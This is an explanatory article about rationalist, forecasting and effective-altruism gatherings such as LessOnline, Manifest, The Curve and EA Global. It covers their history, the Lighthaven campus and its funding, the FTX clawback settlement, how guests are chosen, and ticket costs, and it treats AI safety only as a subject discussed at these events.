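# Rationalist and forecasting conferences as a social setting for AI safety work

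## The rationalist community and its gatherings

The rationalists are a loose movement of people who try to reason and decide better, and who came together around a handful of blogs. The two most important are LessWrong, which the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in February 2009, and Slate Star Codex, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013 and has continued since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. The movement is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses. Each June several hundred of them gather with forecasters, AI researchers and donors at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, has run the campus since 2023. In October a partly different group, including members of Congress and AI executives, comes to Berkeley for a weekend devoted solely to AI. People who work on AI safety (research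 and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control) use these events to argue, find colleagues and look for jobs and funding.

### Who the rationalists are

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky had shared with the economist Robin Hanson since 2006. Its core texts are Yudkowsky's "Sequences", a long series of essays on cognitive biases and how to weigh evidence. The tool that recurs most in them is Bayes' theorem, a rule for how much to change one's mind in response to evidence. The theorem is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and then sees evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as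 if it is false should move to even odds. This is why rationalists often put percentages on possibilities that other people leave vague, including human extinction.

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky also published a long Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero uses rationalist methods of reasoning, and a quarter of the 1,636 readers who answered a 2013 survey had found LessWrong through it. The community has no membership roll, and people at its edges often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Of the 558 users who answered LessWrong's survey for 2023, 75% were cisgender men and 10% were women; most were between 25 and 35, and almost half lived in the United States. Because these respondents were willing to complete a long online survey, they are at best a rough guide to who attends the community's festivals.

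The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good. In a 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 LessWrong users, or about 22%, called themselves effective altruists. Among effective altruists who answered a 2014 survey, 31% had first heard of EA through LessWrong, but by 2020 the share had fallen to 8%. EA had by then found its own ways of recruiting, and it has always had large concerns, such as global health and farmed animals, that get little attention on LessWrong.

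Both movements worried about AI well before most of the public did. The rationalists did so largely because their founder, Yudkowsky, brought the concern with him. He had helped set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, nine years before LessWrong began, and had come to think that an AI far more capable than people could destroy them. The blog was partly meant to build a readership that could follow that argument, and some of those readers might then give money to the institute.

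Several other things kept AI safety a central concern of the rationalist community. Researchers such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai worked out ideas about controlling advanced AI in LessWrong posts when few university departments had a place for such work. In 2018 the site's operators opened a companion forum for technical research. Rationalists were also used to multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes, which made them readier than most to take an odd-sounding danger seriously. Effective altruists, looking for neglected problems, reached AI by a similar calculation. Rich sympathisers, among them the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave money to organisations in these circles. A sceptic can read the same history as LessWrong's founder passing his preoccupation on to his readers. The history alone does not settle which reading is right,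 since an idea can spread for social reasons and still be true.

### Betting as a way of thinking

Prediction markets are the other main interest at these gatherings. They trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance that the bill will pass.

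If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 30 cents, a buyer who puts the chance of a payout at *p* expects an average profit of *p* minus 0.30 dollars. Someone who believes the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 20% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance. On Polymarket, one of the large exchanges, every question has a single percentage that, as The New Critic put it, "doubles as both probability and price". The price only approximates the probability, because fees distort it, a trader's money may sit idle for months before a contract pays out, and a market with a dozen participants can be badly wrong for a long time.

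Prediction markets appeal to rationalists because betting requires them to express a vague opinion as a number, which can then be publicly scored against the outcome. Robin Hanson has argued for decades that institutions should use such markets to make decisions. Manifold, the company behind the Manifest festival, runs its markets in a play currency called mana, and its users create them on almost any topic.

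### From lecture hall to campfire

The first regular gathering was the Singularity Summit, a lecture series that the Singularity Institute ran yearly from 2006 to 2012, beginning at Stanford University. Speakers addressed a large audience on the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence.

In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off from the institute, began running small workshops where participants practised techniques from psychology and decision theory on their own habits and plans. In December 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on the thinking skills of people trying to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. Workshops that had taught clear thinking to anybody thus became partly training for AI safety work. CFAR held about 60 workshops up to early 2020 and resumed them with a revised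 programme in 2025.

Effective altruists held their first summit in 2013. It grew into EA Global, a conference series run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its largest 2015 conference took place at Google's offices in Mountain View, where Elon Musk spoke and a panel on the dangers of advanced AI was one of the main events. Dylan Matthews, covering it for Vox, praised parts of the weekend but worried that AI risk was crowding out the fight against extreme poverty. EA Global has since become far larger than anything the rationalists run. Its London conference in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, the most so far, according to EA Global (2025). Local groups organise smaller versions called EAGx. Both series publish attendance and survey figures, so they are the best available comparison where the only evidence about the rationalist festivals is anecdotal.

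Two meetings from the same years worked quite differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, brought AI researchers together by invitation in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Puerto Rico meeting led to a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Asilomar led to a set of principles signed by several thousand researchers. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) called the Puerto Rico meeting a landmark and explained the wider run of successes by treating AI researchers and campaigners as an epistemic community, a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of proof and who advise on policy. Such networks are most persuasive before the terms of a debate are settled, and the terms of the AI debate were still unsettled in 2015.

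There are two reasons for caution in applying that account to rationalist festivals. The network Belfield describes covers the whole field, including the Google employees who protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, and rationalists were one part of it. Also, more than a dozen other sets of AI principles followed Asilomar's, but that doesn't prove the meeting led to them.

Manifest, a lighter kind of gathering, began in 2023, not 2024 as some summaries say. Manifold advertised the "inaugural" gathering of forecasters for 22–24 September 2023 in Berkeley, and Manifold (2024) promoted the festival of 7–9 June 2024 as the second. The organisers had hoped for 500 to 700 people that June. A company blog post, *A weekend in Berkeley with prediction market enthusiasts* (2024), put the turnout at 500 and described a crowd of AI safety workers, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, market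 traders and academics. This description of the mix is one visitor's impression and isn't based on an organiser's count.

Lightcone started LessOnline because its people had enjoyed Manifest. In *some thoughts on LessOnline*, written before the first edition in 2024, one of the organisers recalled that Manifest had felt wholesome partly because nobody was pitching it as the conference for people saving the world. When Manifold asked to return to Lighthaven and add a summer camp, Lightcone decided to hold its own festival the weekend before. The organiser hoped the mood would be "CFAR Reunion meets Manifest", as roomy as a 60-person private retreat but with 200 to 400 guests. The event was intended for a broader audience than LessWrong's, as a family reunion for the whole world of economics bloggers, science writers and argumentative atheists that the site grew out of. The organiser therefore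 thought the name LessOnline was a mistake, but had no better one.

The two festivals have been scheduled together ever since. In 2026 LessOnline ran from 5 to 7 June and Manifest from 12 to 14 June, with a loosely organised Summer Camp on the days between, so guests could stay for all ten days.

The Curve, the newest of the serious-minded conferences, was first held in 2024 and drew some 220 people. It helped lead to the formation of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that revived the event the next year and now runs it. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) gives a planned attendance of 250, but the writer Eli Pariser estimates in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that about 350 came. The speaker list in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* (2026) extends well beyond the rationalists' usual circle and includes two members of the House of Representatives, the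 president of the service workers' union SEIU, a retired Air Force general, and the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Part of the programme runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The Curve, a policy conference, still overlaps with the rationalist festivals. Scott Alexander was on the guest list for the first LessOnline, spoke at Manifest in 2025 and was on the bill for The Curve in 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also spoke at Manifest and was on the bill for The Curve. The Curve has also adopted the festivals' late nights, nooks for private conversation and standing advice to skip sessions and talk to people instead.

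| Event | Organiser | First year | Latest dates | Attendance | Subject | Place of AI in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessOnline | Lightcone Infrastructure | 2024 | 5–7 June 2026 | Plan for 200–400 in 2024; no figure in the 2026 announcement | Blogging, reasoning, truth-seeking | No breakdown; a constant topic of conversation |
| Manifest | Manifold, with Manifund as co-host in 2025 | 2023 | 12–14 June 2026 | About 500 in 2024; forecast of 500–650 for 2026 | Forecasting, prediction markets and much else | 4 of 16 previewed items in 2025 |
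| The Curve | Golden Gate Institute for AI, with Manifund as co-host in 2025 | 2024 | 2–4 October 2026 | 220 in 2024; about 350 in 2025; "a few hundred" in 2026 | The course and effects of AI | All of it |

Manifund is a charity that funds projects through an online platform, and it grew out of Manifold. The attendance column mixes plans, forecasts and estimates, and only The Curve's 2024 figure is an organiser's statement of how many people came. The range for Manifest 2026 is what its organisers expected two months before the event. LessOnline (2026) lists dates and prices but no attendance figures. The phrase in the table for The Curve 2026 comes from Pariser (2026), *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*.

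### How much of it is about AI

The share of the programme devoted to AI is clear for The Curve, but for Manifest it depends on what one counts. Manifest's *Schedule* for 2025 previews 16 items, four of which name AI or language models in their titles, including an argument about AI between Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, and the entrepreneur Emmett Shear. But organisers choose the previewed items, while a good part of the full timetable consists of talks, workshops and games that ticket holders can add without anyone selecting them.

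On the Saturday of Manifest 2024, a visitor could have spent every hour from ten until two on AI: a reading group on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted very rapid progress; a talk by Ben Mann of Anthropic on the company's safety policy; a debate on whether to pause AI development or speed it up; and a discussion, with Alexander on the panel, of why informed people disagree so much about the danger. Sessions in the same hours included speed friending, poker and a workshop on the Danish art of being cosy. The mix had changed little two years later. WIRED's *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* (2026) describes talks about markets alongside sessions on the odds that AI will kill everyone and lessons on improving one's sex life.

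Timetables also leave out the conversations at dinner and around the fire, which by most accounts are what people come for. In *LessOnline 2026*, the blogger nomagicpill (2026) wrote that discussions of AI were never more than five feet away, though the festival was nominally about blogging. nomagicpill also wrote that in 2025 some guests were still hesitant about the idea that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any mental work a person can) was close, but that a year later many of them had accepted it, and apprehension outweighed excitement. This is one guest's account of a gathering of several hundred, and AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the change of mood may not have come from talking with other guests. nomagicpill credited both the conversations and the improvement in AI, mentioning the conversations first.

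## The Lighthaven campus and who pays for it

Most of these conversations take place at Lighthaven, which occupies the former Rose Garden Inn at 2740 Telegraph Avenue in south Berkeley. Lightcone bought the inn for $16.5 million in November 2022 with a loan from Jaan Tallinn. Rent now pays most of the campus's costs, and Lightcone covers the rest with gifts from a fairly small number of donors.

### From inn to campus

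Lightcone's staff were mostly web developers before they moved into hospitality. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, explained the change in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), an appeal to donors. LessWrong users kept telling the staff that their work suffered most from a lack of collaborators and detailed feedback, which a better website could do little to fix. From 2021 Lightcone ran a shared office in downtown Berkeley, at a cost of about $1 million a year. It then calculated that a mortgage would cost about as much per square foot as the office rent, and looked for a property to buy.

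The inn had about 40 rooms. It had more water damage and mould than Habryka had expected, and the renovation cost about $6 million. Lightcone spent about $1.2 million more on the property next door. Friends of the organisation were using the site before it was finished. Readers of Astral Codex Ten held a meetup there in May 2023, and the first Manifest took place there that September. A week after Manifest, Lightcone announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* (2023) that anyone could apply to rent the seven buildings, for roughly $100 to $250 per person per day.

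The campus has about 30,000 square feet of space. *Lighthaven*, its entry in the PartySlate venue directory, gives a capacity of 400 people seated or 600 standing. More than 600 people came to LessOnline in 2025.

Habryka took much of the design from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose *A Pattern Language* catalogues features that make buildings and towns pleasant to live in. The campus is full of indoor and outdoor nooks meant for conversations among two to six people. Few hold more than about eight comfortably, so larger groups tend to split. In the corridor of an ordinary conference centre, people have to stand, and a conversation can grow to 20 people. At conferences that asked about the venue, the average rating was 9.4 out of 10, and the 360 people who returned LessOnline's feedback form in 2025 gave it 9.1.

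### The tenants

Outside groups organise nearly everything that happens on the campus. In 2025 Lightcone itself ran only LessOnline and Inkhaven, a residency for writers. The largest customer that year was MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, which booked space for five months. LessWrong's *Lighthaven* lists events including Manifest, an EAGx conference and ILIAD, a conference on AI alignment theory (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). The Curve is also held there.

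Other bookings have little or nothing to do with AI. The Progress Conference is for people interested in economic growth and technology, and the writer Duncan Sabien has held a convention called DunCon there. PartySlate advertises the campus for weddings.

Inkhaven is an example of what Lightcone can do because it owns both a forum and a campus. In November 2025, 41 writers came to live at Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day. Most paid between $2,000 and $4,000, about half of them with financial help. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts averaged 50 points in readers' votes, compared with 28 for everyone else's. Some of that difference may be because residents voted for one another or because the programme attracted people who already wrote well. Lightcone estimates it lost about $50,000 on the month, mainly because it could have rented the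 rooms to someone else.

### What the campus earns and costs

Lightcone has published forecasts and results for the campus for two years. The 2024 results date from that November, so they include an estimate for the rest of the year.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staff and taxes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest on the loan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
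| Income | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Demand has exceeded the forecast both times, but so have costs. The campus was supposed to break even in 2025. It took in $600,000 more than planned but spent $1 million more, leaving a shortfall of about $400,000. About $300,000 of the spending was property tax, from which Lightcone has sought an exemption. If the tax authority grants the exemption and refunds the money, the refund will cover most of the shortfall.

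Lightcone used a formula to set the rent for clients it already knew. It asked the client for *W*, the highest price at which they would still prefer Lighthaven to the next best venue, and estimated *C*, its own extra cost of hosting the event. The rent was then (*W* + *C*)/2, which splits the gain equally. For example, a client who would pay up to $100,000 for an event that costs Lightcone $50,000 to host pays $75,000. On average *W* was about twice *C*, as in this example, so the campus was worth about a third more to these clients than they paid for it.

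Habryka used that ratio to argue for subsidising the campus. If a year's rent is $2.8 million, the tenants get about $3.7 million of value, so a donor who thinks the tenants deserve funding should be content as long as the campus costs less than that. The 2025 figures also meet this condition. The ratio may be too low, since clients knew that a higher answer would raise their rent. But the argument shouldn't persuade a donor who doubts that the tenants' work does any good, and it assumes that clients who didn't take part in the exercise value the campus as highly as those who did.

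The MATS fellowship, which brought in about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the campus's income, is moving to its own premises. Habryka expects the move to help in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, but he predicts that total income will rise by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

### A short list of donors

In 2022 Lightcone had three main funders. One was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which mostly advises Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. The third was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose chief donor is Tallinn. FTX went bankrupt that November. Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone or almost anything else that involved building the rationalist community.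 Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

Habryka says these funders left for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might embarrass Moskovitz. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought LessWrong had done a lot of good for AI safety but had no strong view on the merits of Lightcone's other projects, including the campus. Rose said Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that the decision could have gone either way.

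Individual donors covered part of the shortfall. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. A donor known as Drethelin opened the 2024 appeal with $150,000, and a garden on the campus is now named after the donor. The appeal sought $3 million and had raised a little over $2 million when it closed. Further grants arrived in mid-2025, in time for Lightcone to pay its deferred 2024 interest. Lightcone spent $3.1 million of donations across all its projects in 2025, almost exactly what it received.

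Lightcone wanted to raise at least $2 million for 2026. Habryka warned that with less than $1.4 million the organisation would probably close and start selling the campus. Alexander recommended the appeal to readers in *Open Thread 413*. By June 2026 the counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* stood at $1,457,155, just above Habryka's $1.4 million threshold. That total may not include gifts made by other routes.

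Lightcone depends most of all on Tallinn, who lent it $20 million through Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd, a company he owned. Habryka explained this on LessWrong after a reader found Slimrock's name in the property records and asked about it. The loan covered the whole purchase price and $3.5 million of repairs. The mortgage is interest-only, so the $1 million a year that Lightcone pays, or 5%, does not reduce the debt.

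CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous critic on a forum hostile to the rationalists, objects that donations to Lightcone really go to Slimrock, which can take the freshly renovated campus if the payments stop. This is partly right. Rent covered the running costs in 2025 and about $600,000 of that year's interest, so donors paid the other $400,000, plus the $1 million held over from 2024. Some of what Tallinn gives Lightcone can therefore return to him as interest. But seizing the campus would be a poor way to make money. Habryka has guessed that it is worth about $20 million as a conference venue and perhaps $15 million as a hotel, so Slimrock could lose millions in a sale.

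### The money from FTX

Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate (the people managing what is left of it) can reclaim gifts the company made in the previous two years if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A charity may have to repay such a gift even if it took the money in good faith and has already spent it.

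FTX's estate sued for $4.9 million on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists CFAR first among the defendants because Lightcone was then legally a project of CFAR. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), the estate also complained that CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023. Habryka conceded that some had gone unanswered, on the advice of every lawyer consulted, and later thought this had probably been a mistake. Before the suit, Lightcone had offered to settle for about $700,000, but the estate refused.

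The two sides also disagreed about whether FTX had helped to buy the inn. FTX had put up a $1 million deposit, which was due back once the sale went through. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. Habryka told SFGate that the money was probably still with the escrow company, which had been trying to return it, and that Lightcone had never held any of it. Tallinn's loan supports Habryka's account, since it covered the full price without the deposit. The estate also believed, but had not yet proved, that part of a $1.5 million grant from October had gone into the purchase and renovation.

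FTX influenced the decision to buy, regardless of what happened to the deposit. Its staff urged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka has said that without FTX nobody would have been willing to take the risk of funding the project.

The parties had settled by November 2024. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, about a third of the claim, plus legal fees equal to roughly 15% of what FTX had given it. Tallinn and a company linked to SFF advanced the settlement money. In return, Tallinn pays only half of any grant SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld halves total $1.29 million, which will take several years. Lightcone also lost FTX as a large funder because of the bankruptcy.

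### One organisation in charge

Lightcone runs the rationalists' main forum, their main venue and one of their festivals, with a core staff of about seven. It also helped build the system through which SFF and other funders have distributed more than $100 million. Habryka helps choose grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work. Someone who fell out badly with him could therefore have trouble in several places at once.

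Lightcone's funding has some safeguards against conflicts of interest. About half of SFF's evaluators have had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with its staff, and Lightcone does not apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. No comparable safeguards govern who may use the campus, but in practice Lightcone rents to people it strongly disapproves of. Habryka has said that no group's actions deserve more condemnation than those of the teams at the leading companies that make AI systems more powerful, and that Lighthaven would probably host their retreats anyway.

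This openness has annoyed some supporters. After the campus hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, one critic urged people to stop donating and reported that friends regretted their gifts. The friends had thought they were paying for a place devoted to humanity's long-term future, which is how Lighthaven's website describes it. Their complaint about the description is fair, but if Lighthaven rented only to allies, it would have more control over the community and earn less rent.

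Donors can't easily support one part of Lightcone without the others. Some would pay for the campus but not for new LessWrong features, and at least one wanted the organisation to split up. Habryka answered that the same few people work on everything and that the largest bills are fixed, so earmarked gifts would change little. If the money ran out, the campus would go up for sale and LessWrong would need someone else to run it at the same time.

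In Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, one of Manifest's organisers wrote that the festival "only happened because Lighthaven existed". The organiser recalled walking around the May 2023 meetup and thinking that a conference there would be fairly easy to run. Lightcone's staff then taught the inexperienced organisers about catering, security and layout. This account is good evidence about how the festival began, but weaker evidence that Manifest would end without the campus, because Berkeley has other venues and the rent formula implies that a typical client would consider leaving if the price rose by a third.

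Groups that use the same venue also come to share a reputation. Protos called the building "right-wing" in its headline because of some guests at Manifest 2024, whom the Guardian had written about that June. But Manifold had invited them, and Lightcone had only rented out the rooms. Others object to sex-themed events on the campus. The wariness extends to Lightcone's work elsewhere. In 2025 it built a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. The report's team asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer saying that they had hired it to make a website quickly and did not endorse its other activities or its philosophy.

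## How guests are chosen and a weekend is run

Lightcone provides the venues, but each event's organisers choose the speakers. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who went on to run Manifund, made most of those choices for Manifest. He published his working notes on the first festival, held in 2023, and publicly explained his invitations after the second. LessOnline finds its guests in much the same way. EA Global, by contrast, screens everyone who wants to attend.

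### Filling Manifest

Chen started by writing to a long list of writers whose work he read obsessively and pleading with them to come. In his notes for Manifold, he estimated that he spent about 70% of his preparation time contacting people. He planned the festival with Saul Munn, a college freshman he had taken on after two video calls, and both worked on it in their spare time until a month beforehand. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2024* (2024) gives the attendance at that first festival as 250.

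The organisers then used the names of people who had accepted to advertise the conference. Chen had learned at Future Forum, an earlier conference he helped to run, that speakers' biographies get other people excited about coming. The 2023 announcement therefore named Robin Hanson and several other guests before it gave the date. For 2025 the organisers added prediction markets. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* (2025) lists 16 notable guests who had said they were coming and lets readers bet on whether each would attend. In an archived copy, the odds are 100% for 14 of them and 0% for Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, and Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of the exchange Kalshi. The odds gave ticket buyers some protection against the common problem of famous guests being advertised but not turning up.

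Chen also spent about a day going through his personal contacts for people he had met in San Francisco and Berkeley who he thought "should meet each other", even if they knew nothing about forecasting. This brought in people whom a forecasting conference would normally miss, but it also favoured those already in his social circles.

By 2024, the Manifest website featured 57 speakers. Chen wrote in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024) that he had personally invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests. He looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival and would interest many attendees. He cared much less about whether they had something discreditable in their past, and a few of his choices started a public dispute.

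Everyone else could buy a ticket. In 2023 Manifold told readers, "If you're reading this, you're invited!" In 2024 the organisers would have turned away only a short list of people, because of past misconduct in rationalist or EA circles. Rachel Weinberg's *Manifesting Manifest* (2024) lists Chen's principles, including that all people should be invited and all attendees should contribute. Weinberg is married to Chen and organised the 2024 festival with him and Munn, so her account is a fond one, but the open ticket sales support it. Chen also had a personal reason to favour open admission, because EA Global had rejected his first application. He agreed with Scott Alexander that it should be open to anyone.

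Open ticket sales make a festival harder to plan. In the last days before Manifest 2024, people were still buying tickets, the caterers were slow to reply, and Weinberg worried that the food would run out. The name badges hadn't arrived either. During the festival, the three organisers could not oversee 500 to 600 people themselves, so they left nearly everything to volunteers, caterers and hosts. This went so smoothly that the organisers had to look for things to do.

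LessOnline relies even more on well-known names. For the first festival, in 2024, Lightcone invited more than 100 writers free of charge, and most of them came. It then sold over 300 tickets, according to *LessOnline 2025 early bird tickets on sale* (2025). So up to a quarter of the guests were there because an organiser liked their writing. In the *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*, the organisers said they wanted "Longform, thoughtful writing, earnestly trying to figure stuff out", a style they thought social media had pushed aside.

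### Letting guests fill the schedule

At both festivals, guests run much of the programme. Chen had seen at Future Forum that some of the best sessions were those attendees ran themselves, so he left room for them at Manifest. On the Friday afternoon of Manifest 2024, for example, James Grugett of Manifold spoke in one of the halls about the future of prediction markets. At the same time, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who was not one of the 57 featured speakers, led a discussion in an attic about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Manifest's timetable lists both sessions in the same format.

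Anyone who buys a ticket to LessOnline can add a session to a shared online schedule about a day later. Ben Pace, one of Lightcone's organisers, suggested debates, workshops, story readings and singalongs. He also suggested "memo sessions", in which a small group reads a short essay on the spot and then questions its author. He thought these worked best when the essay defended a surprising claim that some people in the room would reject.

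Nobody checks beforehand how many people want to hear a talk, so some rooms overflow while others are nearly empty. Fan conventions spread the crowd by scheduling their most popular events at the same time, but organisers can't do that if any guest can book any slot. Booking early has also become an advantage. In 2025 guests had filled most of the LessOnline schedule before the festival began, and at least one person who had hoped to choose a topic on the day found few slots left.

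### How EA Global does it

Applicants to EA Global fill in a form about their work and plans, and staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism decide whom to admit. According to the Centre's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, they look for people who understand the core ideas of effective altruism and have acted on them, for example in their choice of job or degree. They sometimes admit people with weaker ties to the movement whose professional background could help other attendees. The purpose, according to the Centre's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, is "a curated networking experience".

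Approval covers every EA Global in the same year, and according to *EA Global 2026*, rejected applicants can reapply for the next conference. David Solar (2026) wrote in *David Solar's quick takes* that the bar for admission is more accessible than people often assume. Solar helps to organise the conference and was trying to attract applications, so this is slightly weaker evidence than an acceptance rate would be.

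One or two weeks before the conference, successful applicants get access to Swapcard, an app where they write a profile, search for people they want to meet and propose a time and place. Most meetings are one-on-one and last half an hour, and keen attendees fit in 10 to 15 a day. A student who wants advice from a particular researcher can ask for it directly, which is much easier than joining a group of people who already know one another.

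Some regulars think the conference relies too heavily on one-on-one meetings. Back-to-back meetings are exhausting, and people who book them all in advance can't use what they learn on Friday to decide whom to see on Saturday. Groups of three to six are hard to arrange in the app. There is also less casual conversation, because most pairs are in a private meeting and most people standing alone are waiting for one. The organisers of a 2022 EAGx conference in Prague tried to address this by switching off the app's meeting slots for part of the time.

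The evidence for one-on-one meetings comes mainly from feedback forms. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x*, a staff member describes them as one of the most valuable parts of the conference, but notes a slight rise in complaints about a few that had gone badly. A member of the events team has acknowledged that it doesn't explicitly track the effect of group conversations, which makes it hard to compare the two fairly. One attendee who had only seven meetings at the New York conference in 2025 enjoyed the slower pace but met fewer people and left with fewer useful ideas than in other years. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that cutting the meetings would have drawbacks.

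Lighthaven's nooks make it easy to join a small group and leave after ten minutes. A confident guest with no fixed plan probably does better there than at EA Global, which is probably better for a shy guest with a specific question.

### What it costs to come

| Event | Standard ticket | Ways to pay less |
|---|---|---|
| LessOnline 2024 | $400, later $500 | One cent off per point of LessWrong karma |
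| LessOnline 2025 | $450 for early buyers | Volunteering |
| LessOnline 2026 | $550, then $675 from 7 April | Buying early |
| Manifest 2024 | $399, later $499 | Buying early |
| All three June events, 2026 | $1,250, later $1,500 | Already a discount on separate tickets |
| EA Global | $500 by default | Free or reduced tickets on request, some travel support |

Karma is the running total of votes that a user's posts and comments have received on LessWrong. The 2024 karma discount, which Lightcone announced in *A Festival of Writers Who are Wrong on the Internet*, was a small reward for people already well known on the site. Someone with 10,000 points saved $100, and a free ticket required 40,000.

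A LessOnline ticket includes breakfast, lunch and dinner. An undated version of the festival's website lists cheaper day passes, free entry for children of 13 and under, and a $350 ticket for volunteers who work three four-hour shifts. Volunteers who can't afford the $350 can get a full refund after their shifts.

Lodging costs extra, and in December 2025 Lighthaven charged between $85 and $390 a night, according to a booking page preserved by Longterm Wiki. At those rates, a guest who paid $675 for LessOnline and stayed three nights would spend between $930 and $1,845 before travel. Rooms may well cost more during the festivals, when several hundred people want them at once.

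In the comments on Scott Aaronson's *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, the computer scientist's account of LessOnline 2025, an unemployed reader in the Bay Area asked whether they could turn up at the campus with a laptop and join in. Aaronson thought they probably could and suggested writing to Lightcone. Another reader lived on the wrong coast and couldn't afford to move. Volunteering could solve the first reader's problem, but it wouldn't pay for the second reader's flight. Locals can also go to Manifest's Friday night market, which is free and open to the public.

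Cost deters fewer people from attending EA Global, where students and job seekers can ask for a free ticket and some applicants get help with travel. EA Global and EAGx conferences cost between $500 and $2,000 per person to run, with EA Global near the top of that range, so even a guest who pays the full $500 usually gets a subsidy. The centre has been cutting travel support and serving fewer meals to save money.

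Some people stay away for reasons other than price. One would-be guest gave up on LessOnline because they couldn't find out where it was. The festival's and the venue's websites both gave the location only as Berkeley, and an enquiry went unanswered.

### A weekend at LessOnline

nomagicpill, the blogger who found AI inescapable at LessOnline in 2026, had also been there the year before and wrote about both visits. Guests in 2025 began by filling in a profile for the others to browse, and could ask an AI model in the festival's app whom they ought to meet. At the opening session the organisers gave the usual advice to skip sessions. Aaronson gives two reasons for this advice: small-group conversations were better, and the session rooms were too small.

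The sessions that nomagicpill (2025) liked included a question-and-answer hour with the economist Scott Sumner, a fitting clinic for reusable respirators, a talk on choosing embryos for health or intelligence, and a tasting of beers for people who don't like beer. nomagicpill also almost persuaded another guest, who had a flight to catch in a few hours, to give a talk on the history of firearms.

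Between sessions, nomagicpill chatted with whoever was nearby and later regretted it. Two strangers would spend several minutes finding a topic, and if it was dull, leaving politely took another five or ten. nomagicpill concluded that searching the profiles first would have saved a lot of time. The argument for EA Global's app is similar.

Aaronson had no trouble starting conversations because people kept recognising the name on his badge, and walking between buildings could take him hours. He remembered the weekend as one enormous conversation from morning until night, and he spent part of it in research meetings about AI alignment with colleagues. nomagicpill didn't find the famous guests intimidating and noticed people pulling rank only twice. Badges showed names but not job titles, so guests sometimes talked to someone for half an hour before learning that the person held a prestigious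 post.

Games and music help strangers to mix. One guest, who had crossed the country for the first LessOnline, was on the way to breakfast when five people in the courtyard offered a place in a game of Zendo, in which players try to work out a hidden rule. The guest decided then that the trip was worth it. The guests' favourite event that year was a dance party with the Fooming Shoggoths, who have AI-generated songs about subjects such as Bayes' theorem. Aaronson enjoyed most of the weekend but found it very hard to dance to the songs without cringing.

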